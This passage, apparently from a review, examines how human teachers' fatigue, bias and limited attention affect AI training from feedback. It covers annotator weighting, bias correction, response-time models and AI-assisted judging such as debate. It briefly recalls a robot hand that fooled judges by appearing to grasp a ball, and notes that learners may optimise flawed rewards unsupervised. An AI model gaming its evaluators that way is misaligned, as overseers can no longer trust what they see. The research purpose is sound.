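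But scoring requires the teacher to keep her standard constant all day, and the people who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 evidently didn't. If she becomes ten points stricter after lunch, all her afternoon scores drop, but her comparisons stay the same because she judges both answers by the same standard. Ranking avoids this problem too, but four long answers are a lot to hold in mind. Scores are therefore most useful for short items with clear instructions, or when it matters whether both answers are bad.

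When two answers seem equally good, a forced choice makes the teacher guess. Bıyık and colleagues also modelled a teacher who can press an "About Equal" button, using δ for the smallest difference she can perceive. If δ is 1, the modelled teacher presses the button 46 per cent of the time when the options are equal in value, 22 per cent when they differ by two points, and 4 per cent when they differ by four. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they had the button. The experiments with real people didn't include it.

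An "about equal" button may also obscure whether two summaries are close in quality or the teacher missed the difference between them. Someone who checked both and found them equally good would press it, but so might someone who gave up on page 3. A learner that treats both answers as judgments of equal quality will conclude that the penalty clause doesn't matter. A separate "I can't tell" button would let a teacher admit that she doesn't know, although people paid by the task could use it to skip the hard comparisons.

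Shortening the material is the most direct way to save effort. Christiano's team showed people clips of one or two seconds, and Zhang and colleagues report that this approach needed human feedback on as little as 1 per cent of the agent's actions. Written answers can be shortened too. At average reading speed, two 60-word excerpts take 30 seconds, compared with three minutes and 22 seconds for two 400-word answers. But a random 60-word excerpt covers only 15 per cent of a 400-word answer, so it will usually miss an error confined to one sentence. It also can't show that the beginning of the answer contradicts the end. Video clips have a similar limit, since a two-second clip can't show a robot falling over a second later.

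### Checklists

A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones, such as whether each date is correct and whether the answer does what the user asked. This helps with memory, because the teacher keeps only one criterion in mind at a time. It also shows the learner what was wrong. But it doesn't reduce the reading. A teacher who reads two 400-word answers once for each of five criteria needs about 17 minutes.

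Narrow questions don't necessarily produce independent answers either. The crowdworkers in Hosking's study marked each kind of error separately, but their overall impression of a text seemed to influence several of the marks.

A checklist can also omit something important or give it too little weight. If nobody thought to include penalty clauses, even the most careful annotator will give the two contract summaries the same marks. If penalties are one of ten equally weighted items, leaving out the clause lowers the score by 10 per cent, perhaps no more than misspelling a name would. Training would then favour answers that satisfy the list, so summaries that leave out the clause could become more common.

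NVIDIA's project reduced this risk by asking annotators for an overall preference as well as separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and coherence. If annotators often prefer the lower-rated answer, either the list of qualities omits something they care about or they are responding to something they shouldn't, such as layout. Reading their written reasons may show which explanation is right.

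The learner can also ask people which features matter. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, by Cakmak and Thomaz, distinguishes between asking for a label, asking for a demonstration and asking about a feature, such as whether an object's colour matters. According to Georgia Tech, where they worked, 72 per cent of participants considered feature questions the smartest. Participants were judging how the questions sounded, which is only weak evidence of how much a robot learns from the answers. Feature questions also work only for features that the robot can already represent.

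### What constant questions do to a teacher

Researchers usually test active querying on a program that answers every question. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, tested it with 24 people, who used paper shapes to teach a humanoid robot simple concepts. A "house" was a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour. Each person taught one concept under each of four conditions: the robot asked no questions, asked one after every example, asked only when its rules called for a question, or asked only when the teacher invited one.

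Only six of the 24 teachers taught their concept exactly when they were asked no questions. They did significantly better with each of the three kinds of questioning, and there was no significant difference between the three. But everyone taught without questions first, and each method was always used with the same concept, so practice and easier concepts may explain some of the improvement.

People rated constant questions the easiest to work with, and one explained that "I didn't have to think". But constant questions also made them feel they had the least control. Asked to choose between the two more restrained versions, two thirds preferred the one that let them decide when the robot could ask.

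Amershi and colleagues present the same research as a warning. They report that the stream of questions annoyed people, and that some said it made them "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. These are comments from individual participants. The measurements showed that, on average, people estimated the robot's progress more accurately when it asked questions than when it didn't. Still, a teacher who has stopped thinking can't notice that the robot is asking about the wrong things, which is the one mistake active querying can't correct by itself.

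The questions didn't save a significant amount of time either. People underestimated how much the robot had learned and kept teaching it after it had finished. The stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues would let a robot tell people when it was done, which might have saved that time.

People answered a larger share of the robot's questions when it asked constantly than when it asked less often, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. One likely reason is that the robot could ask for only one shape to be changed at a time, so some of its questions only prepared for a more useful one. These preparatory questions made up a larger share of the total when the robot asked less often, and people often noticed that the robot already had the answer. A learner that asks rarely should therefore make each question worth answering.

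### Breaks and shorter sessions

Asking the same questions with breaks in between may also help. Apart from Dai's use of games and cartoons with crowd workers, the evidence for breaks comes mainly from vigilance experiments. This evidence makes breaks a reasonable precaution for labelling, but it doesn't show how long or frequent they should be.

A learner can also be designed to cope with a teacher who comes and goes. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for people who teach a robot while doing other things. It asks for their attention only when the robot has little information about a situation and is unsure what feedback they would give. At other times, they can take a break or do another task while the robot continues to learn by trial and error. The ThriftyDAgger experiment shows the benefit of such an arrangement,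 since people got more done at both the card game and the robot task when the robots interrupted them less, but it doesn't show that rest improved their judgment.

Caps on session length have less support. None of these experiments compared capped sessions with uncapped ones. Refusals among Anthropic's testers fell after 50 requests, but session length may not have caused the fall, so it doesn't establish that a cap at that point would help. A cap could also do harm if annotators need an hour of practice to do their best work.

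Another option is to give each question to the least tired annotator. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* tested this only in simulation. Before a team can use such a rule with real annotators, it needs to know how quickly their judgement declines as they tire, and whether a ten-minute break or a night's sleep restores it.

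## Can the learner correct for its teacher's limits?

A teacher will label some examples carelessly, however well the learner chooses its questions. The learner can limit the damage if it can work out which labels to trust, or what caused the teacher's mistakes.

### Trusting some teachers more

Several annotators often judge the same pair of answers. If they make their mistakes independently and the learner knows how often each of them is right, the best way to combine their votes is to give each annotator a weight of

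weight = log[q / (1 − q)]

where q is her accuracy. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so one careful annotator outvotes five poor ones who all disagree with her. An annotator who guesses gets zero.

It is hard to find out how accurate each person is. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an exam could identify reliable evaluators. Ten people with university degrees answered 20 reasoning questions. They then judged whether GPT-4 had answered 25 multiple-choice questions correctly, and later judged the same answers again. High scorers repeated their verdict 92 per cent of the time and low scorers 45 per cent. High scorers disagreed with an expert on 8 per cent of answers and low scorers on 34 per cent. By the formula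 above, one high scorer would get nearly as much weight as four low scorers.

This is very little evidence. The paper doesn't give the size of the two groups, and in one place it calls them legal experts and the general population, so they may have differed in more than their reasoning. A single psychology student supplied all the expert verdicts. The 45 per cent is also odd, because someone who is right 66 per cent of the time should agree with herself at least 55 per cent of the time on average, even if her second verdict is unrelated to her first. The study of Mechanical Turk workers gives better support for screening, since workers' performance on their first five tasks predicted their later accuracy fairly well.

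Chat services can't set their users an exam. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing each user answers from two different models, one stronger than the other. If careful users pick the stronger model's answer with probability μ, the earlier formula for random lapses implies that a user who pays attention a share η of the time picks it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

If a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model's answer 98 per cent of the time (μ = 0.98), a user who picks it 74 per cent of the time has an attentiveness (η) of 0.5. Applied to thousands of users, the same method alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness from a guess about how attentiveness varies among them and using those estimates to improve the guess.

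Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who gave 50 labels each, with a reward model standing in for the careful user. They dropped the least attentive fifth of users and trained a chatbot on the remaining labels. Its win rate against the original chatbot rose from 58 to 64 per cent in one test, but only from 67 to 68 in another. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering did not help, although the win rate would have risen from 59 to 67 per cent if the learner had known who was attentive. The learner also has to know μ in advance, because a 60 per cent share could come from a fully attentive user when μ is 0.6 or from a mostly careless one when μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest that experts label a few dozen examples first.

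### Who gets filtered out

The tested version also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user who likes short answers might prefer the weaker model half the time, and the method would treat her as someone who clicks at random.

Any method that measures reliability by agreement with other people can mistake a minority preference for error. Suppose annotators normally report their own preference correctly 90 per cent of the time, but a minority wants something different from the majority in a quarter of the comparisons. An annotator from the minority will match the majority's preference 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). So will an annotator from the majority who flips a coin for half her answers. A filter that removes the careless annotator will also remove the one from the minority, and the machine will then learn as if everyone shared the majority's preferences.

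Comparing a person with her own earlier answers avoids this, but filtering by consistency can still change the outcome, as it did for about one in nine harm verdicts in the PluriHarms simulation. A project could also measure reliability only on questions with undisputed answers, then apply the weights to the disputed ones. Alsagheer and colleagues used only undisputed questions. They warn that annotators recruited for their low cost already come from too few cultures, and an exam for annotators could easily narrow the pool further.

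### Trusting some labels more

Even a reliable annotator gets some questions wrong, so it may be better to weight individual labels. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this through the rationality parameter β, which says how strongly choices follow the difference in score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

Most projects use one β for all labels. This can't correct a systematic error, because changing β only rescales the scores. The new method gives every label its own value:

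β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

A language model sees the question, both answers and the person's choice, and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the label. The researchers tune θ, the value of D at which β falls to 0.5, and k, which sets how sharply β falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. When the two answers have equal scores, the first label changes those scores about 55 times as much as the second.

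D depends on both the question and the answer the person chose. In a well-known puzzle, people read a description of a woman called Linda and tend to judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. Because D takes the answer into account, the method can treat only the wrong labels on this question as unreliable, instead of discarding the right ones too.

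The researchers built pairs of answers, one correct and one reflecting a known bias, and marked the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of the labels. The table shows how often language models trained on these labels answered 2,900 new questions correctly. The untrained model was right 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Labels favouring the biased answer | Correct with the same β for all labels | Correct with a separate β for each label |
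|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Training on mostly biased labels without a correction was far worse than not training at all. But no person gave any of these labels, and most of the improvement may have come from the judge, the language model that estimated D. Each pair had one correct answer and one biased answer, so a judge that can identify the biased answer has also identified the correct one. The correction raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but by one point at most for the four it detected less than 55 per cent of the time. The baselines all used fixed or random values of β, so comparing the correction with them doesn't reveal whether the labels added any information to the judge's estimates.

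The judge also needed correcting because it was usually wrong on some types of bias. The researchers checked it against 20 annotated examples of each type and reversed its verdicts where necessary. Decades of research have documented biases such as the one in the Linda puzzle, but nobody has a comparable list of the errors a tired annotator makes when comparing two long answers.

### Late, missing and abandoned feedback

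Someone who trains an agent live reacts a moment late, misses some actions and eventually goes home. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, designed a learner for such a teacher. It keeps two separate estimates for each action. H predicts whether the teacher would approve, and Q predicts the reward the agent will eventually earn from the task itself, such as the points for reaching the end of a maze. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

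αQ × Q + αH × H

The weight on the teacher's approval, αH, starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.01 per cent at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps. The learner trains H only on reactions the teacher gave, including stored earlier ones, so it doesn't treat silence as approval or disapproval. It applies each reaction to the last few actions because it can't tell which of them the teacher meant.

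In the experiments, a program played the teacher and approved whenever the agent moved closer to its goal. Its feedback came immediately 30 per cent of the time, one step late 60 per cent and two steps late 10 per cent. A simpler learner, which added the feedback to the reward for the latest action, benefited when there were no delays but did no better than a learner without a teacher when there were. Arakawa and colleagues' learner handled the delays, although it wrongly treated all three as equally likely. It also kept improving after the teacher left following the 30th attempt, whereas an earlier method that learned only from approval stopped improving.

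The researchers also had a small robot car learn a maze from a person's facial expressions. The car learned it even though their software misread about 15 per cent of the expressions.

This approach needs a reliable reward for the learner to use once the teacher leaves. A maze provides one, but nobody can write one down for human values. If the reward were flawed, the learner would keep optimising it without supervision. The weight on the teacher's feedback also shrinks on a fixed schedule, so the learner trusts a teacher less after 10,000 steps even if she is still paying close attention.

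### What hesitation reveals

The time a person takes to answer may show whether a choice was easy. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until she has enough to choose. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the option she prefers at an average rate v, which is higher when her preference is stronger. She picks option A when the evidence reaches +a and option B when it reaches −a, so a measures how cautious she is.

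Score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. At the moment she decides, the evidence equals a times her choice. The noise averages out to zero over many decisions, so the drift must account for the average evidence, and it contributes v for every unit of time. Therefore

a × mean choice = v × mean time

and

mean choice / mean time = v / a

If a stays the same, this ratio measures how strong her preference is. The table shows what happens when a changes and the noise stays at one unit.

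| Teacher | v | a | Picks A | Mean time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, normal caution | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Weaker preference, normal caution | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Strong preference, hasty | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 2 |
| Strong preference, very cautious | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the ratio correctly shows that one preference is twice as strong as the other. In the third, the teacher hurries and decides on half the usual evidence. She makes more mistakes, but the learner's estimate of her preference doubles because she answers so quickly. If fatigue makes people hasty, comparisons made late in a session will seem to reveal stronger preferences than the same comparisons made earlier. If fatigue also halves the rate at which she takes in evidence, the two changes cancel out and the ratio returns to 1, although she picks A only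 62 per cent of the time.

In principle, the learner can detect a change in caution, because the log-odds of her choices equal 2av. In the third row, the log-odds are 1, so av is 0.5. Multiplying this by the ratio gives v² = 1, so v is 1, which is the correct preference. But the learner needs many answers to the same question from the same person in the same state, and preference datasets often have only one. It also has to assume that fatigue doesn't change the noise.

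Shen Li and co-workers proposed in 2024 that machines use this ratio to learn preferences. In simulations based on three existing sets of human choices, a learner that used response times found the best option faster than one that used choices alone. Response times helped most when preferences were strong. With a at 1, for example, people pick A 98 per cent of the time when v is 2 and 99.8 per cent when v is 3, so a learner would need many choices to tell the two values of v apart. The mean response times differ much more, at 0.48 and 0.33.

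Xing looked for the same effect in 31,854 decisions by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was on every trial. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, so a learner would have to combine many timings to estimate it.

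The drift-diffusion model fits these averages reasonably well. When there is no drift, the mean time is a², so 2.2 seconds gives an a of about 1.5. A mean time of 1.4 seconds then implies that people should be right 94 per cent of the time on the easiest trials. Xing's fitted curve gives 97 per cent.

People also differed in skill. The slope linking the true difference to their choices varied sixfold, so on a difference of one step, the least sensitive person would be right 61 per cent of the time and the most sensitive 94 per cent. Xing also found that people tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. One extra second of looking was associated with about as large a change in their choices as one more step in the true difference, but people may look longer at something because they are about to choose it.

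Judging bars takes about two seconds, but reading two 400-word answers takes more than three minutes, so the time before a label mostly reflects reading speed and text length. A teacher who answers quickly may have a strong preference, or she may have skipped the second answer. Response times would be easier to interpret if annotation software also recorded when she finished reading, for example through scrolling or eye movements.

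### Inferring habits and budgets

A learner can also try to work out how its teacher makes decisions, including the mistakes she tends to make. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes work by Owain Evans and co-workers, whose learner inferred people's preferences and planning biases together. One such bias is *hyperbolic discounting*, which makes people give too much weight to whatever is about to happen.

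Suppose someone decides at noon to eat salad at seven, but then orders pizza. Pizza is worth 6 points to her as she eats it, salad is worth 10 points an hour after she eats it, and she divides each value by one plus the delay in hours. At noon, pizza seems worth 6/8 = 0.75 and salad 10/9 = 1.11. At seven, pizza seems worth 6 and salad 5. A learner that assumes she makes only random errors would infer from one choice each way that she is nearly indifferent between them. A learner that accounts for her bias toward immediate rewards can explain both choices with a single set of values, in which salad is worth more.

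Limited thinking can be treated in a similar way. In 2024, Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues published a method that infers how much computation a person does before she acts. In chess, the amounts they inferred were related to the players' skill. If a learner knows that a player looks only two moves ahead, it won't conclude that she doesn't want to win when she misses a checkmate four moves ahead. The same idea could apply to reading. If a learner could tell that an annotator usually stops after 300 words, it wouldn't treat her silence about an error at word 700 as a sign that the error doesn't matter.

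These methods start with a list of possible biases or a way of measuring effort. In 2019, Rohin Shah and co-workers tried to do without such a list by training a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans, whatever her biases. Their method sometimes inferred her goals better than one that assumed the wrong bias. But replacing exact planning with a neural network lost more accuracy than the added flexibility gained, and they concluded that learners still need some built-in knowledge of how people err.

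### What the teacher thought she saw

The judges who praised the robot hand in front of the ball wanted it to grasp the ball and believed that it had. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner should apply the praise to what the teacher believed had happened. If the learner knows that she thought she saw a grasp, it can infer from her praise for a fake grasp that she wants a real one.

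In their theory, the teacher cares about a set of features, such as whether the robot holds the ball. Her feedback on what she observes is

feedback = Σ (strength of the feature she believes is present) × (value of the feature)

The learner is assumed to know the teacher's beliefs and uses them to work out her values, but sometimes it can't. Suppose a teacher who reviews programs believes that every program that works is also secure, and she gives 3 points to a program she thinks is both. The learner can't tell whether she gave 3 points for working and none for security, or 1 for working and 2 for security. If she later drops that belief and gives 1 point to a program she thinks works but isn't secure, the learner can infer that she gives 1 point for working and 2 for security.

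Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the value of every possible behaviour if the teacher's beliefs about what she sees vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. A combination she never believes in is a problem only if it can occur. If every working program really were secure, for example, the learner would never need to know the value of working and the value of security separately.

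Developers don't know what features a teacher thinks in, let alone what she believes about each of them. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can replace the true one, provided the learner can translate it into hers with a weighted sum that respects her beliefs. They suggest taking this set from the internal workings of a large language model. The paper is entirely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that the method works with real teachers. The method also requires the learner to know that the camera angle fooled the teacher by hiding the gap between hand and ball, and the original learner had no way of representing this.

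### Why behaviour isn't enough

All these methods assume something about how the teacher's choices relate to her values, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that they must. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The learner sees only her behaviour π, and a pair (p, R) explains it if p(R) = π.

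For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. It could simply ignore R and always produce π. An annotator who picks the polite answer every time may therefore

- prefer polite answers and choose well,
- prefer rude answers and always choose the one she likes less, or
- have no preference and pick polite answers out of habit.

The three explanations predict the same labels in every situation the learner could put the teacher in. This problem is harder than the earlier one of separating value from attention and default tendencies in comparisons, because it remains even if the learner can see everything the teacher would ever do.

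A machine that knows nothing about the planner always risks an expected loss of at least half the largest possible loss. For example, a machine might have to choose once between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1 to its teacher. If it picks an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, it loses 2 points compared with the best choice. It can limit its expected loss to 1 by flipping a coin, but no strategy does better in the worst case.

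When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program contains enough information to produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. But adding a few lines to that program turns it into one of the absurd explanations, such as "the person wants to do exactly what they do", so the absurd explanations are among the shortest available.

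The explanation we would accept is probably longer, since it has to specify each of the teacher's biases and how strong it is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They point out that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, so a sensible explanation contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. They do prove that simplicity barely distinguishes a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and plans perversely, because two minus signs turn one into the other. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

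Asking the person what she wants doesn't avoid the result on its own, because her answer and the time she takes to give it are also behaviour. The learner has to assume that her statements are mostly sincere, or that she answers faster when her preference is strong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They note that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

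To rule out the mirror image, a learner only needs to assume that people usually pick what they prefer when a question is easy and the stakes are clear. It can also measure its teacher's limits by watching her on tasks where it already knows what she is trying to do. For example, a developer could plant errors in 100 summaries and find that an annotator misses most of those on the last page. The learner would still have to assume that she reads other summaries the same way. The theorem doesn't rule out these methods, but it does mean that a developer must supply the assumptions and can't expect to learn them from a larger dataset.

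### The cost of a wrong correction

A mistaken assumption about the teacher can do more harm than ignoring her limits. Suppose that answer A is better than answer B by one point, and that the teacher reads carefully and has no bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. But A is longer, and the learner wrongly believes that length adds 1.4 to her log-odds of picking A. It considers two possibilities, that A is better by a point or that B is, and expects her to pick A about 92 times in the first case and 60 in the second. The actual count fits the second case better, so the learner gives odds of more than 80,000 to one that B is better, when it would have correctly favored A if it had made no correction for length.

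More labels make this problem worse because they make the learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. A learner that considered a range of possible biases would stay less certain but would also learn more slowly.

Small mistakes in a correction may do little damage. The maze learner did well even though its assumptions about delays were wrong. In the study of altered rationality, the researchers added random errors to the judge's estimates until it identified the biased answer only 57 per cent of the time. By their measure, the correction still helped slightly more than it hurt. That test covered the weights rather than a newly trained chatbot, and it did not include systematic errors. A judge that consistently favoured confident prose, for example, would give the teacher the most weight when she made the same mistake.

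## Do AI assistants make people better judges?

A learner that corrects for its teacher's mistakes has to guess what she missed, so it may be safer to help her see it. Take the contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause on page 40. If the contract is 20,000 words long, reading it takes 84 minutes at average speed, so few annotators will reach the clause. But if an AI assistant quotes the clause and points out that the summary omits it, an annotator can confirm both claims in about a minute and still decide for herself how much the omission matters.

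AI assistants can help people judge work by pointing out flaws that are easier to check than to find. Anyone who can run a program can quickly test an assistant's claim that the program crashes on an empty list, but a claim that an essay misreads its sources may take as long to check as it took to discover.

### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest method, a model reads a question and an answer and writes a *critique*, a list of problems that each refer to a quoted passage. A person checks each problem and then judges the answer. If the model misses a penalty clause in a contract, for example, the critique won't help her notice it.

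In *debate*, a method Geoffrey Irving and co-workers proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposite answers and reply to each other for several rounds, and a judge decides which is right. Developers who train models this way reward the winner, so if one debater hides a clause that weakens its case, its opponent gains by quoting it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge would have to read in an ideal debate. The first debater writes down every step of a long computation. The second either accepts it or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that step, so she needs at most

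log₂(number of steps) + 3

bits. For a million steps, that is about 20 bits to read which step the second debater disputes, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs.

The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. A real debater may sense that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the false step. The formula also counts bits rather than the time needed to check them. Checking a logic gate takes an instant, but a judge may need to read the rest of a legal argument to understand one disputed step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate (2026)* likewise represents human judgement as an oracle that answers whenever a debate protocol queries it, and aims to keep those queries rare.

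The third method, *task decomposition*, splits a large judgement into smaller ones. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback (2021)* applies it to texts too long for a person to judge as a whole. Suppose a model condenses each 1,000-word passage of a 100,000-word novel to 100 words, then joins the summaries and condenses them the same way until only one is left. A person can compare any summary with its source in under five minutes. Checking all of them would take about eight and a half hours, longer than reading the novel, but many people can share the work.

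People can judge most parts of a task correctly and still get the whole wrong. If each of 100 parts has to be right and people judge each correctly 99 per cent of the time, they judge all 100 correctly only 37 per cent of the time. Splitting a task can also hide flaws. The person checking the summary of chapter 2 may think a clue is unimportant, and the people checking the summary of the whole book then never see it. The book-summarising paper leaves open how many real tasks can be split this way, and a brief search found no experiment that compared people's accuracy on a whole judgement with their accuracy on its parts.

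### Evidence without a verdict

Critiques and debates have been tested more on people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of AI help. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked crowdworkers whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. Their assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it.

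The main comparison covers the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least confident. The assistant judged 60.5 per cent of these correctly, while people without help judged 69.3 per cent correctly. People's accuracy improved significantly only when they saw search results and quotations with no reasoning or verdict, and it then reached 73.3 per cent.

The quotations helped when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing people the assistant's reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the assistant was right, raising their accuracy to 86 per cent, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people without help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

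One group saw a simple debate, with one set of evidence and reasoning for each verdict, and did no better than people without help. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues think many people may have ignored it.

The quotations also stopped helping in a later round with people from the same pool. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, apparently through practice. Showing everything, including the verdict and its confidence score, significantly lowered accuracy in that round. A team that tests an assistant on beginners may therefore keep using it after it has started to lower accuracy.

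### Debates before human judges

Two recent experiments with longer debates had better results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several factual claims before and after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. In the single-adviser arrangement, which researchers call *consultancy*, the adviser argued for an assigned answer that was right half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while accuracy with the adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0. Both belief groups gained about seven points from debate.

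Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged the groups so that about half the people in each started with a false belief about the general topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they saw one debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

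The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. The improvement is significant, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten percentage points below the other group, so it had more room to improve.

Voting helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to those of confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

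Earlier work tested judges who lacked access to the evidence, which is a different limit from that of an annotator who has a 40-page contract but no time to read it. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, debate helped in experiments where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but short debates without full access to the text didn't help. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used the hidden-text design and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Judges in this design resemble the people who couldn't see the gap between the robot hand and the ball.

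### Compared with copying the answer

People can easily outperform a single adviser who is wrong half the time, but real assistants are usually right, so people can do fairly well by agreeing with them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested in *Confirmation bias* whether people could do better than they would by always agreeing.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot was right on three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying the chatbot.

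The chatbot was wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and people got 72 of these right. The overall score implies that they also abandoned the chatbot's answer on roughly 100 questions where it was right. The 72 correct answers overstate people's skill, because in 20 of those conversations the chatbot itself switched to the right answer. Recchia and colleagues found only 40 cases in which people caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them.

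The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and half also saw a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73 per cent and the other group 74. After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, neither group was more accurate than GPT-4 alone, and both had become more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

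A current assistant might suggest better checks than these older models, but judges would also find it harder to do better than copying its answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The participants may have succeeded mostly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy will help less as models come to know everything their judges know.

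Copying the AI's answers is also worthless as supervision. If an annotator always accepts them, her labels may be 75 per cent accurate, but they correct none of the AI's errors. Studies that report accuracy for people with assistants should therefore also report it separately for the questions the assistant gets wrong.

### What a minute buys

Reading a debate takes time the judge could use for something else. Suppose the two answers are equally likely to be right, and the judge picks the right one with probability q regardless of which it is. Her verdict then provides 1 − H(q) bits of information about the right answer, where H(q) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes/no outcome with probability q. Dividing this by the minutes she took gives a rough measure of the information gained per minute of her attention.

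| Judgement | Correct | Bits | Minutes | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70.1% | 0.12 | 11 | 0.011 |
| After questioning a chatbot (Recchia and colleagues) | 71% | 0.13 | 7 | 0.019 |
| After research with an AI answer to hand (Recchia and colleagues) | 74% | 0.17 | 20 | 0.009 |
| Copying the AI's answer (Recchia and colleagues) | 75% | 0.19 | almost none | – |

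The questions differed, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that these verdicts take a lot of time for the information they supply. Rahman's judges supplied 0.05 bits each before the debate. If a first guess takes one minute, 11 people making one guess each would supply over four times as much information as one person who spends 11 minutes on a debate.

That holds only if the 11 people make unrelated mistakes. If they share a false belief, spending 11 minutes to change one person's mind may be worthwhile. Debate therefore makes most sense for errors that many judges share, and Carro and Rahman designed their experiments around such errors. Neither experiment compared 11 minutes of debate with 11 minutes of searching the web, which would be a fairer test of debate's value.

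By the same measure, the quotations in Jain's study made each label worth nearly 50 per cent more, assuming that accurate and inaccurate sentences were equally common. The quotations are worth using if they add less than half to the time a label takes. People gave about 14 ratings an hour on average across all ten groups, but that average doesn't show whether the quotations slowed them down or saved them a search.

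### Flaws that aren't there

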